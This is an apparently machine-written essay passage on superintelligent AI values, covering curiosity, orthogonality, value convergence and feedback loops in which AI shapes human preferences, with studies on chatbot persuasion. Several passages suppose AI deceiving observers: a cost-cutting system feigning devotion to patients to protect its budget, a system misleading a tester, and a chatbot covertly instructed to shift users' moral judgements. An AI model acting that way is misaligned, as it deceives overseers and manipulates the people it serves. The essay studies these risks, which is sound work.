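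The argument depends on the system continuing to obey people. If Musk is right that people can't control a vastly more intelligent system, the order to stop will eventually have no effect, and the system's own goals will matter. Alexander's advice would still give people time to work out what those goals should be, which is very valuable given how little anyone knows about them.

### Whether a mind would choose to be curious

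Musk and Alexander both discuss a system whose builders try to make it curious. Other people expect curiosity to appear on its own, because a mind that never investigated anything would be too ignorant to become a superintelligence. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that any capable mind must investigate what it doesn't understand, but they reject the conclusion that it must be curious. They argue that it could decide what to investigate by estimating the value of information, without taking joy in discovery.

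Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind could investigate surprises effectively without enjoying it. The obvious objection is that nobody can calculate the value of a surprise, such as buried treasure found by digging up an odd patch of soil for no particular reason. They answer that people have instincts about which oddities deserve a look, and that those instincts come from cases where looking proved useful in the past. People are very curious about a strange squawking in the bathroom, for example, but not about a hand that is still attached to its wrist. A different kind of mind could study the same record and adopt a policy of always investigating squawking and digging up odd patches of soil when digging took little effort. It would then adjust the policy as results came in.

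A superintelligence's curiosity might favour useful explanations more than human curiosity does. For a long time, people were satisfied with the explanation that Thor throws lightning bolts, and the mathematics of how lightning works bores many students today, although it is far more useful. Human curiosity evolved long before there was any science for it to favour.

A mind that already investigates whatever is worth investigating would gain nothing by adding a feeling of curiosity. If Anyone Builds It compares this to a pill that makes people feel delighted whenever they open a car door. People can open car doors when it's useful without loving it, and someone who did love it might stand in the car park opening and closing the door instead of buying groceries. Likewise, the titanium cube maker would turn down a pill for curiosity, because time spent on fascinating puzzles would leave less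 time for making cubes.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about boredom, which might seem necessary to stop a mind from repeating itself forever. The general problem is the trade-off between trying new options (exploration) and using the best one found so far (exploitation). In the textbook version, an agent faces a row of levers that pay different amounts and doesn't have time to pull them all. It should try some, learn how much the payments vary, and then stay with one lever until time runs out.

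In one thought experiment, a superintelligence wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. No calculation can identify the best cheesecake in advance, so the system might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible recipe, without repeating any. When the improvements became negligible, it would turn the other galaxies into copies of the best cheesecake it had found and eat the same thing forever. It would know that a human would find this unbearably dull but wouldn't care.

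A small model shows why exploration takes up so little of a long future. Suppose the tastiness of each new recipe is a random number between 0 and 1, and the system will eat N cheesecakes in all. If it tries n recipes and then repeats the best one, it can expect a total of

n/2 + (N − n) × n/(n + 1)

because the recipes it tries average a half, and the best of n random draws averages n/(n + 1). The total is highest when n is about √(2(N + 1)) − 1. With 100 cheesecakes to eat, the system should try about 13 recipes. With 10,000 it should try about 140, and with a million about 1,413. A longer future justifies more exploration, but the share of the future that goes to exploring falls from 13% to 0.14%.

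Benson-Tilsen expects a highly capable mind to keep producing new understanding for as long as it runs. The cheesecake eater would be an exception. Its second phase would be much easier to forecast than its first, when nobody could say which recipe would win.

Yudkowsky and Soares are less convincing when they say that an AI which starts out curious might well replace that drive with a more efficient calculation. If it values discovery only as a means to something else, it should make the change. But if discovery is one of its final goals, it has the same reason to keep its curiosity as the cube maker has to keep its goal. It would predict that its rewritten self would skip useless discoveries, which would be a loss by its present goals. Yudkowsky and Soares partly allow for this, since they expect the replacement only in a system that doesn't otherwise prefer to investigate in an emotional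 way.

So a great deal depends on which drives a system acquires in training. Exploration could begin as something that helps the system succeed in training and become something it pursues for its own sake, as collecting keys did for the AI in Salib's example. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language models may mix useful strategies into their final goals, as evolution did with humans, and that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about what to investigate. They doubt that these instincts would closely resemble human curiosity. If they are right, a superintelligence could easily be curious and still not find people interesting, as Musk hopes it would.

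The value of information is also hard to calculate in practice. The textbook formula averages over the possible answers to a question, and no mind can list answers that it hasn't thought of. As Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, a system could avoid this problem with a general policy of investigating oddities whenever doing so takes little effort, but it would then spend time on many things with no visible use, and would look curious from outside. An observer could offer it a puzzle that it knew to be worthless, and that would take a little time or other resources to solve, and see whether it accepted. A system that valued information only as a means to other goals should decline, unless it saw some advantage in misleading the observer.

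The cheesecake eater can stop exploring because its favourite cheesecake will always taste the same. But patients change, and new ones are born who may not be suited to the treatments that worked for their grandparents. If the hospital system's final goal is to serve what patients care about, it will have reason to keep asking them as long as there are patients, even if it doesn't love discovery or find the patients interesting.

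## Whether science and better reasoning would lead minds to the same values

A system that keeps investigating will learn many of the same things as other investigators. Two hospitals on different continents that test the same drugs for long enough will probably agree about which ones work. Some people expect that minds that reason well enough will also come to agree about what is worth pursuing. If they are right, an observer could predict the final goals of a superintelligence without knowing the goals its builders gave it.

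### How evidence brings beliefs together

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, simulates two observers who watch the same coin. The sceptic starts out expecting heads 11% of the time, as if it had already seen one head and eight tails. The optimist expects heads 89% of the time, as if it had seen eight heads and one tail. After n flips, of which k were heads, their estimates are

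sceptic = (1 + k) / (9 + n)

optimist = (8 + k) / (9 + n)

The gap between the two observers' estimates after n flips is 7/(9 + n), however the coin lands. It starts at 0.78, falls to about 0.06 after 100 flips, and is about 0.01 after 600. In the simulation the coin lands heads 65% of the time, and both observers end up close to that figure.

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result. Suppose two observers revise their beliefs by the rules of probability and see the same growing stream of evidence, which would eventually settle every question they have opinions about. Suppose also that neither has ruled out anything the other thinks possible. Then each can be certain that they will come to agree, with the largest difference between their probabilities for any event shrinking towards zero.

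Two observers can satisfy the last condition even if one starts out thinking something 99% likely and the other 1% likely, as Nielsen and Stewart point out in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. But the condition fails if one gives it a probability of zero and the other gives it one in a million. Learning from evidence means multiplying the old probability by some factor, so a probability of zero stays zero. A hospital system that started out certain that water can't carry disease would never learn otherwise, however many outbreaks it saw.

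*Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) describes agreement between observers as arguably the best available stand-in for objectivity, so these conditions for agreement matter. Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality doesn't require them. When there are enough possibilities, an observer has to give some of them a probability of zero, and no rule determines which. The theorem also describes only what the observers expect. It doesn't cover a coin that lands heads exactly 65% of the time, because both observers gave that number a probability of zero, though they still agree about the coin for a different mathematical reason.

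A limited amount of evidence can even make rational observers disagree more. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two forecasters consider an election between two parties. One gives the first party a 42% chance of winning and the other 58%. Both then learn who won the primaries and correctly update their estimates. The forecaster at 42% thinks the first party has picked its weaker candidate and lowers the estimate to 33%. The other thinks it has picked its stronger candidate and raises the estimate to 67%.

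Superintelligences would have far more evidence than election forecasters, so they would probably agree about most of medicine and physics. They could still disagree about what to do with that knowledge.

### From facts to values

Suppose intensive care would give a group of elderly patients ten more months of life, nearly all of them on a ward, while home nursing would give them six months at home. One hospital system's final goal is to maximise months of life, and another's is to maximise months at home. They agree on every number but choose different treatments, and more data about the treatments won't settle the disagreement.

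Agreement about facts would produce agreement about values only if there were a correct answer about what to aim for, minds could find it, and those that found it adopted it as their own aim. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem could help only with the second condition, and only if some evidence would eventually settle moral questions. Nobody has shown what that evidence would be.

Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) presents the question as a dispute between followers of David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Humeans think that people should change their beliefs to fit the world, but that desires can't be rationally criticized. Kantians think that some things are worth wanting and others aren't, so knowledge should change desires, and the desires of rational beings should eventually converge. A reader commenting on the essay objects that Hume never denied that facts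 can change desires. Someone who wants a glass of gin will stop wanting it if they learn that the glass holds petrol. But this changes only an instrumental goal, because the person still wants a pleasant drink. Predicting convergence requires assuming that knowledge changes final goals too.

### The orthogonality thesis

In Bostrom's formulation of the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal could "in principle" be combined with almost any level of intelligence, so intelligence does not determine what a mind wants. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

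Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* argues that intelligent minds need not share the same values, using the example of an alien who pays a million dollars for every paperclip people make. People could work out how to make a lot of paperclips without special difficulty. Since the planning doesn't depend on the money, a mind that simply wanted paperclips could do it too. The weak form of the thesis is that such a mind is possible. The strong form adds that the mind needs no blind spot and is no harder to design than the task of making paperclips requires. The strong form would be false if a paperclip maker could keep its goal only by never thinking clearly about how pointless the goal was.

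Some people go further and say that you can't infer anything about a mind's goals from its intelligence. They conclude that almost any superintelligence would be a disaster, because only a tiny share of possible goals are compatible with human life. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers often mistake this stronger claim for the orthogonality thesis, and that arguments that strange minds are possible provide almost no evidence about how likely they are.

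Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, also objects that a combination of goals and intelligence can be possible without being likely. In principle, he writes, the laws of thermodynamics allow your head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, but nobody worries about that. He argues that people will not pick a superintelligence's goals at random, and that its later versions will grow out of the one they build and teach. Bostrom notes that some possible combinations may be very hard to build. He also thinks it would be easier to give an AI a simple goal than human-like values, but that is a claim about likelihood and needs separate evidence.

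The weak form is enough to refute the claim that a superintelligence is bound to be good. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses it to argue that great capability doesn't guarantee that a system will care about human welfare or the objective moral good. But the hospital's builders can't use the weak form to predict what their system will want after a hundred rewrites. For that they would need to know how likely each goal is, given how people build such systems and how the systems then change.

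*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* lists several reasons why good goals might be more likely than the size of the space of possible goals suggests. The simplest is that almost nobody who builds AI wants to destroy the world. Social behaviour might also be much easier to understand with some real sense of social responsibility than without one. The post concedes that some of these effects could be strong in the short term and much weaker in the long run. This matters here because builders' good intentions shape the first version of the hospital system far more directly than the hundredth.

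### Moral truths that motivate

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, humans and AI have a decent chance of ending up with the same values. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would then follow the moral truth whether or not its designers wanted it to.

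This requires more than moral realism. Knowing the moral truth must also move every possible mind to act on it, a view Arbital calls "universalist moral internalism". *Against Coercion* itself makes this view hard to accept, because it observes that people can break moral laws but not physical ones, and that praise and blame make sense only because people can break moral laws. If a moral agent can know a rule and break it, moral realism might let us predict what a superintelligence would believe about right and wrong, but not what it would do.

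An AI system managing a hospital, with the final goal of cutting costs, could read all of moral philosophy and predict what any philosopher would say about closing a ward, which arguments would persuade the patients, and how guilty the managers would feel. It would use this knowledge to choose the best day to announce the closure, and then close the ward. Arbital describes a paperclip maker of this kind, much like the cube maker that understood happiness and kept its goal. The paperclip maker doesn't disagree with people about what is right, because it isn't trying to work that out, and its reasoning doesn't have to be distorted for it to keep its goal.

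A defender of convergence can reply that the system doesn't truly understand morality. The system may not, but it would still close the ward. The reply helps with prediction only if minds without that understanding would also be too poor at something else, such as planning or science, to become superintelligent. Bostrom describes several ways they could still become superintelligent. An agent might have a desire strong enough to override any moral beliefs it held, become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs, or lack some faculty needed to grasp them fully. It might even be so alien that it has nothing much like beliefs and desires.

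The Oxford University Press essay accepts that a machine could be extremely good at getting what it wants without being rational in Kant's sense. But it argues that a system can't reliably benefit people unless it understands from the inside what it is like to have goals, relationships and distressing experiences. Such a system would have to be a rational agent, so if Kant was right, its values would converge with those of other rational agents. It would also want to understand the universe, since knowledge helps with any goal, and it might discover a God or a cosmic purpose that changed what it wanted. We can't rule out such a discovery, but we have no particular reason to expect one. If the essay is right, convergence would be most likely in the systems that people had worked hardest to make friendly.

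### Petersen's argument

The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to reach a similar conclusion without assuming that moral truths motivate every mind. He starts by arguing that most goals are vague. A system that has to make as many paperclips as possible would need to know whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that could never hold paper because the system has turned all the paper and all the people into clips. Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so he argues that the system will have to learn what its goal is.

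A system needs a standard to learn a better final goal, but it's hard to say what that standard could be. If the system corrects its goal using a deeper goal, the deeper one was its final goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen proposes coherence, meaning how well all of a system's goals and beliefs fit together. He thinks coherence can guide the choice of a goal without being a goal itself.

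Petersen suggests that a coherent agent's plans also rely on the cooperation of its later selves. He draws on an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street described the life of such a person, whom she calls Hortense. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the operating table.

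For software, the line between a later self and a descendant is unclear, because a program can copy or rewrite itself. Petersen argues that a system designing successors to pursue its goals must see that its makers designed it to pursue theirs. A system built to make paperclips would therefore ask why people wanted them, and make useful ones. If its maker was a mad scientist who wanted revenge on a former boss, the system would see that the scientist's goals had origins too, and would find no sharp line between them and other people's goals. It would end up looking for the most coherent way to fit everyone's goals together, which Petersen thinks is roughly what ethical reasoning is.

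The weakest step in the argument is from sharing goals with successors to sharing goals with makers. The cube maker wants its successors to make cubes because that leads to more cubes, but adopting its builders' goals wouldn't have that effect. A doctor can consistently stay a doctor while understanding exactly why her parents wanted her to be a lawyer. Petersen's best answer is that the system is still working out what its goal is, and its makers' intentions are good evidence of that goal. This is true of the hospital system if its builders designed it to treat their intentions and the patients' wishes as evidence. But then its good behaviour depends on that design, and a superintelligence wouldn't behave that way automatically.

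Petersen also accepts that coherence alone isn't enough, citing Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. He grants that his argument may not apply to simple goals. If builders specified a paperclip's exact alloy, shape and size, the system might have nothing left to learn about its goal, in which case Petersen says "we would still be in serious trouble".

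Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. His argument has roughly six steps, and if they were independent and each 82% likely to be right, the chance that all six were right would also be about 30%. That is too low to rely on, as he agrees, but it would still matter to a forecaster.

### Values that move without meeting

Other writers think that intelligence affects values without determining them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls a complete separation between the two unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to expect a connection in evolved minds, but by the same logic the hospital system might learn what it needs to survive and not what its patients need.

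The AI researcher Jessica Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, proposes a more general middle position. Taylor thinks values are oblique to intelligence, meaning they tend to change as a mind becomes more intelligent but don't all end up in the same place. This view lies between orthogonality, where values are basically independent of intelligence, and what Taylor, borrowing a term from the philosopher Nick Land, calls the "diagonal" view, where they converge to a single point as intelligence increases.

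Her main model is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't yet been proved or disproved. Many small programs bet on the statements, and the market's prices serve as the probabilities. Bets on a statement pay out once someone proves or disproves it. But some statements can't be proved or disproved from the starting axioms, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones. Their prices keep shifting to fit with the other prices, but can settle at many different levels. If values are like those prices, further thought will keep changing them without determining where they end up.

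Taylor also argues that behaviour doesn't show how much of a choice comes from beliefs and how much from values. Suppose hospital system A assigns a 25% chance to an epidemic. A new ward would save 80 lives if there is an epidemic and none otherwise. More home nurses would save 20 lives if there is no epidemic and none if there is. A's expected totals are 20 lives for the ward and 15 for the nurses, so it builds the ward. System B assigns a 40% chance to an epidemic, but counts a life saved in an epidemic as half as valuable as any other. Its totals are 16 for the ward and 12 for the nurses. B's totals will be four-fifths of A's for any set of options, so the two systems will always make the same choice.

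More than one mix of beliefs and values may fit a system's behaviour. If so, Taylor doubts that anyone can assume the values stay fixed when reasoning changes the beliefs. She considers this one of her weaker arguments. Engineers could tell A and B apart if they could read the two systems' epidemic forecasts, though that would be harder with a system whose reasoning they couldn't follow.

Some evidence for obliqueness comes from humans. Taylor says that several counterintuitive views, such as that most people are far too cautious about bets, are more common among those who have thought hard about them. More thought seems to move values in a particular direction here, but people who choose to spend years on such questions may have been unusual to begin with.

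Taylor compares the situation to steering a boat in a current, where you won't get where you want to go by ignoring the current or by drifting with it. A forecaster would need to know how strong the current is and which way it runs. Taylor roughly guesses that values are only "3 degrees" away from being diagonal, but she admits that it's unclear what this number measures. The researcher Wei Dai replied that if superintelligences can end up with different values, and people could accept only some of them, then giving a system the right values is as important as ever. That seems right even at three degrees, since a small difference can have large effects over a long enough time.

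### Disagreement that lasts

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject convergence altogether in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*. They think much of AI safety research relies on an unstated "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would all arrive at the same beliefs, values and plans. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Researchers could likewise replace the convergence axiom and build a theory of AI safety that treats disagreement as permanent.

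Leibo and colleagues draw their evidence from human societies. Cultures differ over whether a fair division gives everyone the same or gives more to people who need more, work harder or rank higher. People also differ over whether to value blunt honesty or tact and attention to rank. They argue that many such disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. In their view, societies hold together through courts, customs and habits of compromise, which let people live side by side without agreeing.

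Leibo and colleagues extend this to facts, because communities also differ in what they accept as good evidence, such as experiments, sacred texts or the wisdom of elders. If they mean that evidence has no tendency to bring people into agreement, they go too far, since the two observers of the coin would agree after enough flips in any culture that counted the heads. They soften the claim by accepting that better information can resolve some disagreements.

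The human evidence also has limited bearing on superintelligence. People have a few decades to think, spend most of that time on other things, and often have something to lose by changing their minds. We can't infer from their disagreement whether minds without these limits would agree, though it is evidence against expecting ordinary education and debate to produce moral agreement. Leibo and colleagues also warn that long abstract arguments are fragile, because a small error in a premise can change the conclusion completely. This is a fair criticism of Petersen's six steps and of most arguments about what superintelligences would do.

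A hospital system that followed the advice of Leibo and colleagues would tell patients directly that they were dying in one town and speak to the family first in another. It would adapt as local customs changed, and different authorities would oversee it. In answer to critics who might call this relativism, they argue that people can study rigorously how societies manage conflict, and that some rules, such as the condemnation of war crimes, are widely shared and worth defending. They call these rules human constructions, and a superintelligence that agreed might treat the rules as optional.

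### What would count as evidence

Suppose three countries independently build hospital AIs. The first AI's final goal is to serve what patients care about, the second's is to cut costs, and the third's is to make as many steel beds as possible to an exact design. Each goes through a hundred rewrites. The weak orthogonality thesis is only the claim that minds with such goals can exist, so it makes no prediction about these three, but the other views do.

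| View | What happens to the three systems | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Moral truths motivate every mind | All three come to pursue the same thing, whatever their builders wanted | The cost cutter understands morality well enough to predict any moral judgment, keeps cutting costs, and is as capable as the others |
| Petersen's argument | The first two learn to weigh everyone's goals, but the bed maker may not | A system that is still learning its goal understands what its builders meant and disregards it |
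| Strong orthogonality | No system finds it harder to improve, or to keep its goal, because of what the goal is | Certain goals reliably hold systems back or fall apart as capability grows |
| Obliqueness | All three goals change as understanding grows, but they don't become the same | Goals stay fixed through large gains in understanding, or all end up identical |
| Lasting disagreement | The systems and the communities they serve continue to differ | Free and well-informed discussion reliably ends deep disagreements about values |

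Obliqueness is the hardest of these to refute because it excludes only the two extremes. It would be much more useful if someone could predict which way a particular goal would move.

It matters that the three systems had no contact, because AI systems that have learned from the same human writing may share values for that reason alone. Their agreement would then be weak evidence about what reasoning does by itself. The systems' statements are also weak evidence, because the cost cutter could describe itself as devoted to patients to protect its budget. A better test would be whether it spent money on patients when it believed nobody would find out.

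Even if all three systems converged, their shared goal might not be good for people. The Oxford University Press essay warns that people tend to assume that correct values, or any God a superintelligence might discover, would favour them. A system built to be friendly might instead conclude that people don't matter, and reluctantly set them aside for some higher purpose. Patients could then be worse off with a system that followed the best moral reasoning than with one that never questioned its instructions.

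## What happens when a system responds to human values that it also influences

Better reasoning may not give a superintelligence good values, so its builders might tie its aims to what people value. The builders of the hospital system did this, but the system also influences what patients want, because it decides which treatments they hear about first, who explains them, and what a dying person's last months are like. By the hundredth rewrite, it will be responding to values it helped form, so patients may have less control over its direction than they seem to.

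### Following, learning and extrapolating

Builders can write human values into an AI themselves, which Bostrom calls "direct specification", or give it a method for working those values out, which he calls "indirect normativity". The builders still have to choose the method, but according to *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group summary of part of his book *Superintelligence*, indirect normativity leaves the hard intellectual work to the AI.

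The simplest method is for the system to do what people ask for now, so that their latest requests determine its direction. But people sometimes ask for the wrong thing because they are mistaken about the facts. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his request but doesn't help him. Requests also conflict, and the method doesn't settle what the hospital system should do when a patient asks to go home and the family asks for another operation.

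A system could instead infer what people want from what they do. If it watched Fred take box A, it would have to work out that he wanted the diamond but was wrong about where it was. Otherwise it might conclude that he likes box A. Different combinations of beliefs and values can explain the same choice, as with the two hospital systems that disagreed about an epidemic. What the system infers therefore depends partly on what its designers assume about human error.

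A system that learns this way may also gain by changing the people it learns from. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes this problem in recommender systems, which can have an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Suppose patients who expect to see a doctor every day are satisfied 60% of the time, and those who expect to see one every week are satisfied 90% of the time. A hospital system that maximises satisfaction could raise it by teaching patients to expect weekly visits instead of daily ones.

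Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. In one example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. A system that can read Fred's mind finds that he is really acting out of hatred, which Fred himself believes is never a good reason to kill. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

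Here the direction depends on what people's minds are like and on the rules for extrapolating from them. Yudkowsky names three problems the result can have: it can be unpredictable ("spread"), contradict itself ("muddle"), or be so far from what people now think that they couldn't understand it ("distance"). All three should make the system more cautious, especially about pushing the world towards something specific. It needs less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the system should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

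Hearing the same arguments in a different order can lead a person to a different conclusion. Suppose a patient's wishes lie on a scale from 0 (certainly stay on the ward) to 100 (certainly go home), and each good argument moves the patient halfway to the end it supports. A patient who starts at 50 and hears the argument for home first moves to 75, then back to 37.5, and chooses to stay. If the argument for the ward comes first, the patient moves to 25, then up to 62.5, and chooses to go home. An ideal reasoner who multiplied probabilities would get the same answer in either order, but people aren't ideal reasoners. Yudkowsky expects that different possible futures of Fred would probably write different AIs.

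Yudkowsky wants the system to leave options open where the extrapolation diverges. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes the task as overlaying the possible "reflective equilibria" of the whole species and finding what has the most coherent support among them. A reflective equilibrium is a state people might reach in which further reflection no longer changes their views. This is better than picking one order of arguments arbitrarily, but someone still has to decide which possible futures to include and how much each one counts.

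Someone must also decide whose volition to extrapolate. In an essay on C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that even an inclusive, democratic process would involve far fewer people than it affected if it took place within one generation. Extrapolating from today's patients would protect the result from the system's later influence on people's values, but it would give those patients great power over everyone who comes after them. Consulting each new generation would avoid this, but it would expose the result to the system's influence again.

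### A feedback model

A small model shows how much this influence could matter. Put human values h and the machine's aims m on a line. In each round, people move a share a of the way towards the machine, and the machine moves a share b of the way towards people:

new h = h + a(m − h)

new m = m + b(h − m)

The gap between them shrinks by a share a + b each round. The two movements cancel in the sum b·h + a·m, so that sum never changes. If people start at h₀ and the machine at m₀, they therefore meet at

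(b·h₀ + a·m₀) / (a + b)

Suppose 0 means caring most about time at home and 1 means caring most about living as long as possible. Patients start at 0 and the hospital system at 1, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1.

| Round | Patients' values | System's aims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.01 |

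The system has moved towards the patients in every round, and a survey in round ten would find that its values nearly match theirs. But the patients have moved three-quarters of the way to where the system started. This can happen even when the system's influence is weak, if the system is also slow to respond. With a = 0.03 and b = 0.01, they still meet at 0.75, but it takes more rounds. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, they meet at 0.25.

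Human values also change for other reasons, such as new experiences and new generations. Suppose these push patients' values up by 0.02 a round, so that without the system they would move 2 units in 100 rounds. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the patients and the system end up moving together at only

0.1 × 0.02 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.005

a round, or about half a unit in 100 rounds. The patients stay just 0.05 ahead of the system, so it appears to keep up with them very well while it holds them back to a quarter of their natural pace. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns of a similar effect, in which widely used AI assistants anchor people to values that they would otherwise have left behind.

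Even a weak pull from outside the loop can change where it ends. Suppose that in the original example, patients' own experience of illness also pulls their values a twentieth of the way back to 0 each round. Their values rise to about 0.64 after seven rounds, then slowly fall to 0.22 after 100 rounds and 0.07 after 200. The system's starting point no longer affects the final result, though it affects everyone who falls ill in the meantime. The model treats everyone's values as a single point and gives the system no skill at choosing whom to influence, so these numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast.

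### Feedback through training

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a more detailed version of the loop. A model offers users several outputs, users pick their favourites, and developers train the next model on those choices. Users' tastes also drift towards whatever the model usually produces. When developers train only on these choices, each distinct kind of output is a possible end point. If one kind starts with a large enough advantage, the model eventually produces only that kind, and users come to prefer it.

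Wei and colleagues prove that if enough data from a fixed outside source is mixed in, the model and its users instead approach a single end point, wherever they start. Their experiments with image and text generators agree with this result. The outside data has the same role as the patients' own experience. But whoever chooses the data largely determines the end point, and Wei and colleagues offer an efficient algorithm for doing so. A fixed source can also become outdated, as could a written statement of the builders' original wishes.

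*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) asks when such a loop would fix false beliefs in place. In its mathematical model, many people estimate the same unknown number. Each person repeatedly makes noisy measurements and tells an AI the result, and the AI combines everyone's opinions and reports back. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. They then pass their increased confidence to the AI and receive it again in the next report.

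Whether the echo fades or grows depends on trust. If N counts the people and the AI together, the AI gives each person's opinion a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight λ₂, false beliefs become permanent when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Below this threshold, old errors fade and new measurements bring everyone to the truth. Above it, early errors grow faster than new evidence can correct them. With 100 people and one AI, the threshold is crossed when each weight is slightly above 0.1. In Qiu and colleagues' simulations, beliefs converged on the right answer when the product was 0.9 and on a wrong one in every run when it was 1.1.

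With millions of users, the threshold looks alarmingly easy to pass, but this depends largely on how the AI combines their opinions. If it averaged them and gave the average the weight of a single opinion, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would be λ₂. Beliefs would then lock in only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Similarly, Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each opinion less as the group grows. The model also assumes that there is a true answer. Questions of value may not have one, but people could still become very confident in an opinion that arose by chance.

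Qiu and colleagues also used a language model to simulate 100 people. The simulated people started with opinions from an online debating forum on four topics, including population decline, and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarised their own opinions. On all four topics they converged on an extreme view. In one case, opinions that had been evenly balanced ended at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Language models may be much more obedient to a supposed authority than people are, so this is only weak evidence about people.

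The evidence from real use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and ChatGPT, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages. Variety fell over time among people who used GPT-4 but rose among those who used GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts. But among the same heavy users followed over time, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant loss of variety. Other changes at those dates could also explain the downturns, and less varied messages don't necessarily mean less varied beliefs.

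### Measuring the influence on people

Several experiments in 2026 measured how people change after talking to an AI. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults advise strangers on real dilemmas. Three-quarters first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The others read a fixed text of AI-generated considerations. Afterwards, those who had talked to an AI gave more weight to personal interests, such as success, relative to social ones. The shift was about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations and was similar for all three models. It had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which they handled without AI.

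A system can therefore move many people's priorities in the same direction even when instructed not to push them. Rahman and colleagues detected no convergence on the same ranking of values, but people can all move in one direction and stay as far apart as before. Participants also spent longer on the task when they talked to an AI, which may explain some of the difference.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found a longer-lasting effect when the AI did try to change people's views. Fifty-three people rated acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 to 9 for how wrong they were. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. Where it argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4,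 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

The sample was small, and only 26 people contributed to the result for strictness. The chatbot also always pushed ratings towards the middle, and extreme ratings tend to move that way by chance when people rate something again. The ratings in the neutral condition averaged 5.4, so they had little room to drift in the same way. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, but a study in which the chatbot sometimes pushed people towards the extremes would be more convincing.

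The largest of these experiments, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), found much less influence in ordinary use. It gave some of its 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, those participants' attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36, about ten times as much. Kalla concludes that experiments which assign people to such conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force anyone to have them.

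This is reassuring about present chatbots and politics, but less so about the hospital, because patients have to discuss their treatment with the system, while few people talk to a chatbot about economic policy every day. The long-run influence also depends on whether small effects add up. If an effect of 0.034 standard deviations accumulated every eight weeks without fading, the total after ten years would be about 2.2 standard deviations. If each effect faded by the next conversation, as in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, almost nothing would accumulate. Nobody has yet followed people for long enough to find out.

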